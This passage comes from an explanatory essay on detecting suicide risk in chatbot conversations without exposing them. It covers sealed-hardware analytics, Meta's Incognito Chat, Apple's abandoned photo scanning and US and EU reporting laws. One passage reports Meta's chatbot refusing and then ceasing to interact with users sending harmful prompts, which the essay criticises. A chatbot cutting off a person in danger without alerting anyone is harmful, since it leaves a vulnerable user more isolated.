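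The phone encrypts a transcript and attaches an access policy, which lists the programs that may process it and the privacy settings they must use. A separate service, also running in sealed hardware, holds the keys. Before uploading the transcript, the phone checks that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log, so Google can't secretly give one user a different version. The key service releases keys only to the programs the policy lists.

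Inside the sealed hardware, a small open model, Gemma 3 4B, assigns each transcript to a category. In a June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, Tandon gives the example of a voice note about an insurance claim, containing names, phone numbers and an address, which the model reduces to "Reminder". Another program counts the categories, limits how much one upload can contribute, adds noise and releases the totals. A category with very few recordings, such as Tandon's "Alien encounter", never leaves the sealed hardware.

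Unlike Clio, Google's system doesn't depend on its models to leave out private details, because it adds noise to the totals after the model has answered. Analysts can therefore change the question whenever they like. Even a question written to single out one person would produce only noisy totals. The noise also stops an attacker from isolating one real upload by surrounding it with fakes and then subtracting them.

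Lagzdin and Ramage state the guarantee as ε = 1 for each user, a risk multiplier of about 2.7. In the more cautious technical paper, *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain that the system protects each upload separately, so a developer who wants the guarantee to cover all of a user's uploads together has to schedule them carefully.

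Google has published the code, and anyone can compile it and check that the result has the same fingerprint as the software in the log. This is much stronger than a promise in a privacy policy, but it doesn't rule out every leak. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the size of an encrypted file and a program's running time and pattern of memory use could all leak information. Outsiders also can't verify that uploads expire on schedule. Tandon qualifies the claim of confidentiality with a footnote about known attacks on current hardware.

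The system's capacity is also limited. As of June, it ran only on general-purpose processors and handled up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. That is enough to learn whether people use Recorder for meetings or reminders. A chatbot company could use the same kind of system to count conversations that mention self-harm, and the result would never include Joel's name, but covering all its users would take far more capacity.

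### Private chats that cannot raise an alarm

Meta runs the chatbot itself in sealed hardware. It first described the technology in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025), and in May 2026 it announced Incognito Chat, a private mode for Meta AI. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* quotes Meta's promise that "no one - not even Meta - can read your conversations". The mode handles only text, and Meta keeps no log. According to TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat*, closing the app or locking the phone ends the session and erases its context. The same article reports that Meta was still describing the launch as gradual in August.

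Incognito Chat has safeguards. According to Good Morning America, Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, told reporters that the chatbot will steer people towards helpful information, then refuse to answer, and "eventually even just stop interacting with the user completely". Meta also temporarily blocks people who keep sending harmful prompts, so something in the system must be counting those prompts.

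None of these safeguards alerts anybody. In tests for Mashable's *‘Completely private’: Meta AI gets Incognito Chat* (2026), ordinary conversations with Meta AI on WhatsApp that suggested suicide or violence could trigger human review. Incognito conversations can't, because reviewers would have nothing to read. If a chatbot stops replying to someone in danger and no one else knows, that person may be more alone than before.

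Meta restricts the mode to adults and asks users to confirm their age, with further checks where the law requires them. If Joel claimed to be 18 and was let in, his mother could turn on all of Meta's parental alerts and still receive no alert.

The missing log also protects Meta. MacRumors notes that lawsuits over chatbots' advice have relied on stored conversations. Adam Raine's parents learned what ChatGPT had told their son because they found his chats, but an Incognito conversation would have disappeared from both his phone and the server.

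A company could avoid this by letting users keep a copy that only they can unlock. Lumo, a chatbot that the Swiss company Proton launched in July 2025, stores conversations so that Proton can't decrypt them. Its servers still have to process each message unencrypted to answer it, so Lumo protects old conversations better than new ones. Confer, a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who co-created the messaging app Signal, also generates its replies inside sealed hardware.

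How much to trust such a promise depends on who has checked it. The security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system before launch and found several flaws that broke its privacy protections, all of which Meta has fixed (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). An ordinary user could not have noticed two of the audit's findings. The software never verified the attestation of graphics processors. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the software to compare it with what Meta was running, which the audit rated as a serious problem.

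### Could sealed hardware send the alert?

Sealed hardware can still allow an alert. Joel's phone could attach a policy that lets a detector read his conversation but send out only a fixed message to his mother. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* explains that guarantees about the code in a sealed environment can also limit what the system is used for. Outsiders could therefore check that the alert never quotes the conversation, and nobody at the company would read about the boyfriend.

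If the company's staff can't read the conversation, nobody reviews a flag before a parent is alerted. In the earlier example, too few flags were correct at 99% specificity to justify alerting a parent without review, but enough were correct at 99.9%. A company that wants to hide conversations from its staff therefore needs a detector that makes perhaps a tenth as many false alarms.

The chatbot could make up for some of this by asking Joel questions, or by asking his permission to show a reviewer only the flagged passage. Joel might gladly agree if he had been quoting a song, but he might not answer if he was in danger, so the system would need a rule for what to do when he doesn't reply.

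Nobody could read a random sample of unflagged conversations to find missed cases. Test accounts would still work, and the company could ask adult users to donate some conversations, though people who donate their conversations may not resemble those who hide them.

### Waiting for thirty matches

In its abandoned plan to scan photos, Apple tried to keep human review but prevent reviewers from seeing anything until there was strong evidence. The August 2021 plan covered photos about to be uploaded to iCloud, Apple's online storage. The iPhone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo and compare it with fingerprints of known child-abuse images supplied by at least two child-safety organisations in different countries. It would then upload the photo with an encrypted voucher recording the result. Neither the phone nor Apple could read the result at that point.

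Apple could open the vouchers for matching photos only after an account had about thirty matches. Its staff would then look at low-resolution copies and report confirmed cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging a given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

The threshold depended on mathematics, not on Apple's restraint. In threshold secret sharing, which Adi Shamir invented in 1979, the secret is a number, such as an encryption key. For a threshold of two, imagine a straight line on a graph that crosses the vertical axis at that number. Two points on the line are enough to draw it and find the number, but one point reveals nothing about the number because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. For a threshold of thirty, the line becomes a curve that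 takes thirty points to determine. Each matching photo supplies one point, so with twenty-nine matches Apple would know no more about the key than with none.

Within weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software from Apple's devices and made unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022. It later said that scanning everyone's private photos would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit and could lead to demands to search for other things.

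The method works poorly for conversations. Someone who collects illegal images may have hundreds, but Joel writes only once that he wants to die. A threshold of thirty would miss him, and lowering it to one would leave his privacy unprotected.

False matches are also much more common in text. If a person sends 3,000 messages a year and the detector wrongly flags 1% of them, a typical user would reach the threshold of thirty in about a year without ever being in danger. At a rate of 0.1%, the average would be three a year, and almost nobody would reach thirty if the mistakes were independent. But one person's mistakes can share a cause, so a novelist writing about suicide could reach thirty in a weekend.

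Two people who check whether a photo's fingerprint is on the list will get the same answer. But whether "Sam can have my guitar, I won't need it" counts as a match depends on the detector, and the answer may change when the company retrains it. Thirty such judgements from the same detector are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty, because the same flaw could affect them all.

Secret sharing would work better for dangers that build up slowly, such as an adult who keeps asking a chatbot how to win children's trust. It could also split the key to Joel's conversation between the company and an independent clinician, so that neither could open it alone and a thief who broke into the company's servers would get only one of the two shares needed.

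### Turning the scanner on something else

Two months after Apple announced its plan, Harold Abelson and thirteen other security experts published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, the best-known case against scanning on people's own devices. Like the civil-liberties groups that opposed the plan, they feared that governments would turn the scanner to other targets. That would take only a new list of fingerprints or a retrained model, and users wouldn't notice because the list is secret. They add that criminals could alter images to avoid a match, and that enemies could plant material to cause one. In their view, scanning everyone's device also amounts to searching people nobody suspects.

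Apple replied at the time that it would refuse such demands, and that no single government could add an image because two organisations in different countries had to supply it. A law could override Apple's promise to refuse. Requiring two organisations is a better safeguard, but governments can cooperate. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior British intelligence officials, wrote in 2022 that they had found no reason why scanning on devices couldn't be safe in many situations, but they were writing about child abuse, where the case for searching is strongest.

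A newer reply is to make any change visible. Meta has built a scam detector for WhatsApp that runs entirely on the phone. Meta publishes the model's internal numbers so that researchers can check that it looks only for scams, and lists every version in a public ledger before release so that it can't send a special version to one person. This answers the complaint about secret lists well. A government could still order Meta to publish a broader detector and install it on everyone's phone, but the public would find out. Scammers can also study the published model, which probably makes it easier to evade.

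European lawmakers have argued over compulsory scanning since 2022, when the European Commission proposed letting authorities order services, including encrypted ones, to search for child-abuse images and grooming. Detecting grooming means judging conversations, so it has all the problems of detecting suicide risk. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages and to limit scanning orders to people or groups under reasonable suspicion. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning, which would let companies continue to scan voluntarily. They then had to negotiate a final text with Parliament.

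The objection in *Bugs in Our Pockets* is strongest where nobody outside the conversation could read the messages before, as on WhatsApp. ChatGPT's provider can already read what Joel writes, so moving its detector into sealed hardware with published code would reduce the number of people who can read his messages and make it harder to search for something new in secret. Adding an alert to Incognito Chat would be closer to the WhatsApp case, because Meta promised users that nobody else would know what they said, and even an alert without quotations would reveal part of it.

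## What can a regulator learn without seeing conversations?

A regulator needs to know how many users like Joel a company notices, how many it misses and how quickly it acts. It could learn all of this from figures that name nobody. So far, American states have mostly settled for a yearly count of crisis referrals, which provides much less information. In a crisis referral, the chatbot points the user to a hotline or a similar service; it is not a referral to the police.

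### California's yearly count

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires anyone who offers a companion chatbot to users in the state to report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting on 1 July 2027. The office will post the data online. Operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for detecting and responding to users' suicidal thoughts, and for preventing the chatbot from discussing suicidal thoughts or actions.

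The reports must not identify users and must contain only the items on the list. A company therefore can't use its report to say how many people received referrals or how many of them were under 18, although neither figure would identify anyone. It would have to publish those figures elsewhere.

Companies must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the results are not on the list either. This requirement may be left over from an earlier draft. A California Legislature analysis of that draft describes two other counts, one of how often the company detected suicidal thoughts and one of how often the chatbot brought up suicide. The second was still in the bill in late August 2025, when the Los Angeles Times (2025) described it. The draft also required regular audits by an independent third party. Legislators removed both counts and the audits before the bill became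 law.

The count of times the chatbot raised the subject is probably the greater loss of the two. It would have measured how the product behaves, which is what Adam Raine's parents are suing over. The number of referrals depends mostly on how distressed the users are and how well the detector works.

SB 243 gives the office no power to inspect a company's records. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000, but a single user cannot tell that a yearly total is wrong.

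### Does ChatGPT have to report?

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over time. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Character.AI easily fits the definition, but ChatGPT is harder to classify.

California's legislative analysts have described ChatGPT in different ways. A California Legislature analysis of SB 243 contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, says that ChatGPT and Gemini "can also be companion chatbots". The law's text favours the second view because coverage depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how a company advertises it. If courts preferred the first view,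 the state would collect counts from small companion apps but not from a chatbot with more than a billion users.

### Other states

Oregon and Washington have passed chatbot laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. According to Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026), Oregon requires companies to post a public report by 31 December each year with their referral count and protocol. Washington doesn't require a formal report, but companies must publish the same count on their websites and in their apps.

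The three states' counts will be hard to compare. Washington's protocol must cover eating disorders, so a company could issue more referrals there than in Oregon for the same conversations. Oregon's law applies only to chatbots that remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a personal dialogue, so it leaves out some chatbots that Washington covers. California doesn't specify whether companies should count referrals worldwide or only those to Californians, or whether a hotline number in the middle of an ordinary reply counts as a "notification".

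*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists twelve states with laws on companion chatbots. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm, regular reminders that the chatbot is not human, and crisis referrals, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but the law as passed requires no yearly count. A bill summary from the Colorado General Assembly describes an annual report to the state's attorney general about each company's protocol. A regulator can learn from such a report what a company intends to do, but not how often the company does it.

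### Incident reports in Europe

The European Union's AI Act instead requires reporting when harm occurs. Companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. These include any death or serious damage to someone's health that the AI directly or indirectly led to. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, gives companies ten days to make an initial report of a death after they learn that their model was involved.

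An incident report can reveal a case that the company's detector missed, which a count of referrals can't. But a company usually learns of a user's death only if relatives, the police or a journalist tell it, and it will report the death only if it accepts that its chatbot played a part. A regulator that received three reports in a year therefore couldn't rule out that there had been thirty such deaths.

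### Two companies with the same number

Suppose a homework app and a companion app each have a million users and each report 1,900 crisis referrals for the year, with no user referred more than once.

| | Homework app | Companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of them the detector catches | 90% | 10% |
| Users at risk who get a referral | 900 | 900 |
| Other users who get a referral | 1,000 | 1,000 |
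| **Referrals reported** | **1,900** | **1,900** |
| Users at risk whom the detector misses | 100 | 8,100 |

Both companies would send California the same number, though one misses 81 times as many at-risk users as the other. If the companion app's developers then improved its detector to catch 90% of at-risk users, they would report 9,100 referrals the next year. A journalist could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the app had become almost five times as dangerous. A company worried about such headlines would have a reason not to improve its detector.

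Real counts are harder still to interpret because one person can receive many referrals. According to PolitiFact, OpenAI said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed Adam Raine to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. If each of those had counted as a referral, he alone would have added more than 100 to the total, and the total would not have shown that he died.

Repeated referrals could also make the totals very large. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) applied OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time and got 1.2 million people a week. One referral per person each week would add up to about 62 million a year, but the number of different people could be anywhere from 1.2 million to many times that.

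### Figures that would tell them apart

| Figure | Homework app and companion app | Who publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| Users at risk, by an agreed definition | 1,000 and 9,000 | OpenAI has published an estimate, by its own definition |
| Detector errors on a shared test set | Catches 90% and 10% | Verily and others publish results, but mostly on different tests |
| Time from flag to alert | Could be anything | OpenAI gives targets, not measured times |
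| Share of alerts confirmed as real | 47% for both, if referrals stand in for alerts | Sona's developers, for a small number of assessments |
| Missed cases found later | 100 and 8,100 | Ash's developers, from an audit |

None of the large chatbot companies appears to publish the second, fourth or fifth figure for its alerts.

The share of confirmed alerts would not distinguish the two apps, because it leaves out everyone the detector missed. A regulator that could have only one figure should therefore ask how many cases the detector missed.

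An agreed definition matters because a company can report fewer users at risk by choosing a stricter definition. OpenAI's 0.15% covers explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If another company also counted people who wished they could go to sleep and not wake up, its rate would be higher even if its users were no worse off.

Test results are also easy to mistake for results in real use. ABC7 Bay Area reported that OpenAI's tools fail to direct people to professional help 9% of the time. The figure came from OpenAI's own test of difficult conversations, which measured whether replies met the company's standards. It therefore doesn't show what share of real users in crisis got no hotline.

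A second California bill, AB 1988, proposed a more accurate count but with less privacy. If a user made two credible statements within 72 hours about harming themselves or others, the chatbot would stop replying until a person had reviewed the statements and recorded what to do and why. From 2028, companies would report each year on these pauses. Because a person would have judged every case, the total would include fewer false alarms, such as song lyrics, than a count of automatic referrals. But staff would have to read those conversations, and someone in crisis might be left waiting for a reply.

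### What OpenAI reported about teenagers

OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours without stopping. In nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, the teenager took a break or ended the chat within five minutes.

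These figures are more useful for judging how much time teenagers spend on ChatGPT than whether they are safe. A regulator can learn little from an average about someone like Joel, who might use it for ten minutes on a night when he is in crisis. Fewer than 2% could also mean almost 200,000 people if ChatGPT had ten million teenage users. If SB 243 covers ChatGPT, those users are roughly the only ones who would see the break reminder the law requires every three hours.

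OpenAI presented its break reminder result as a sign that its measures work. Many chats would have ended within those five minutes anyway, so the result means little without a comparison. OpenAI could withhold the reminder from a random sample of conversations and count how many end within the same five minutes.

None of the figures in Geo News' account concerns flags, alerts or delays. *OpenAI's Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, a post from the same day, introduces flashcards, quizzes and a tool for planning college applications. In August the Youth AI Safety Institute had asked how well OpenAI recognises teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. OpenAI's accuracy here affects every other figure about teenagers, because a 15-year-old it mistakes for an adult won't be counted in any of them.

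### Checking the figures

A company could publish all five figures and get them wrong, so a regulator needs a way to check them. The regulator can demand documents, as British Columbia's privacy commissioner did after the Tumbler Ridge killings, but a company may fight the order in court. Other checks rely less on the company's records or keep the conversations on its premises.

Test accounts are the cheapest check and expose no real user. If testers opened ten accounts on each of the two invented apps and described a plan to die, they might get about nine referrals from the homework app and one from the companion app. But if the companion app's detector missed most people because they only hint at suicide, testers who stated a plan outright would still get nine or ten referrals from each app, and the regulator would wrongly conclude that the apps were equally good.

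Tests of parental alerts can end in a dispute like the one between OpenAI and Common Sense Media, but a regulator with legal powers could order the company to produce its logs for the test accounts.

A regulator could also give every company the same set of invented conversations and compare how many each detector flags. Britain's Online Safety Act already lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, require a service to run a test while officials watch the results remotely. However, the Act covers only some chatbots. A company might submit a better detector for the test than the one it normally uses. If the detector ran in sealed hardware, the regulator could rule this out by comparing software fingerprints.

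Auditors working inside the company can study real users. Suppose clinicians at each app read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen users who got no referral. They would expect to find about eight people at risk at the companion app and most likely none at the homework app. They could report those two numbers and take no other data with them, but they would have read the private conversations of 2,000 people, almost all of them in no danger.

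Auditors can also be too trusting. Under a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Facebook had to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy controls every two years. The firm, PwC, found them effective for the two years to February 2017, although Facebook had learned in 2015 that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on its users without their permission. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms, but there too the company chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator could reduce this conflict of interest by choosing the auditor itself and charging the company.

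The same Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator request unpublished data to study risks to society. They can request it from very large platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The company may have to provide the data in a controlled data room, where researchers can analyse it but not take it away. Companies have this duty only after the European Commission designates their service as very large, and in late 2025 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate ChatGPT.

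Researchers in a data room can analyse only what the company puts there. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a large dataset it had given to researchers left out about half of its American users. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, found the error by comparing the data with a report Facebook had published. A chatbot company could make the same kind of mistake by leaving out deleted conversations, since people in crisis may be especially likely to delete theirs. Anthropic let outside teams study Claude's users without seeing any conversations, which protected users better but made misleading results harder to catch.

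### A regulator's own detector

A regulator could also write its own detector, have it run on the company's servers, and receive only the totals. No regulator appears to have done this with a chatbot. The closest example is a pilot under the Christchurch Call, an international effort against terrorist content online, in which outside researchers sent code to LinkedIn and Dailymotion to study their recommendation systems without receiving users' data.

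A second detector makes it possible to estimate how many cases both detectors missed, with a method that biologists use to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. The formula is:

total cases ≈ (cases the first detector found × cases the second found) ÷ cases both found

The companion app's detector found 900 real cases. Suppose the regulator's detector finds 6,300, including 630 of those 900. It has found 70% of the known cases, and if it also found 70% of the rest, there are 9,000 in all and the app missed about 8,100. The regulator needs only three totals for this estimate, and the company could add a little noise to each to hide any one user's contribution.

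The estimate is right only if the two detectors miss cases independently, and they probably won't. Both will detect "I want to die" more easily than a private code. If the regulator's detector found 810 of the company's 900 cases, the estimate would fall to 7,000, leaving out 2,000 people. The totals must also contain only real cases, so somebody still has to read at least a sample of what each detector flagged.

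Users may object more to a government's detector than to a company's, even if no official reads their conversations. Officials should at least publish the detector's code and every update. In the United States, users could also challenge the detector under the Fourth Amendment, because a private company would no longer be searching by its own choice.
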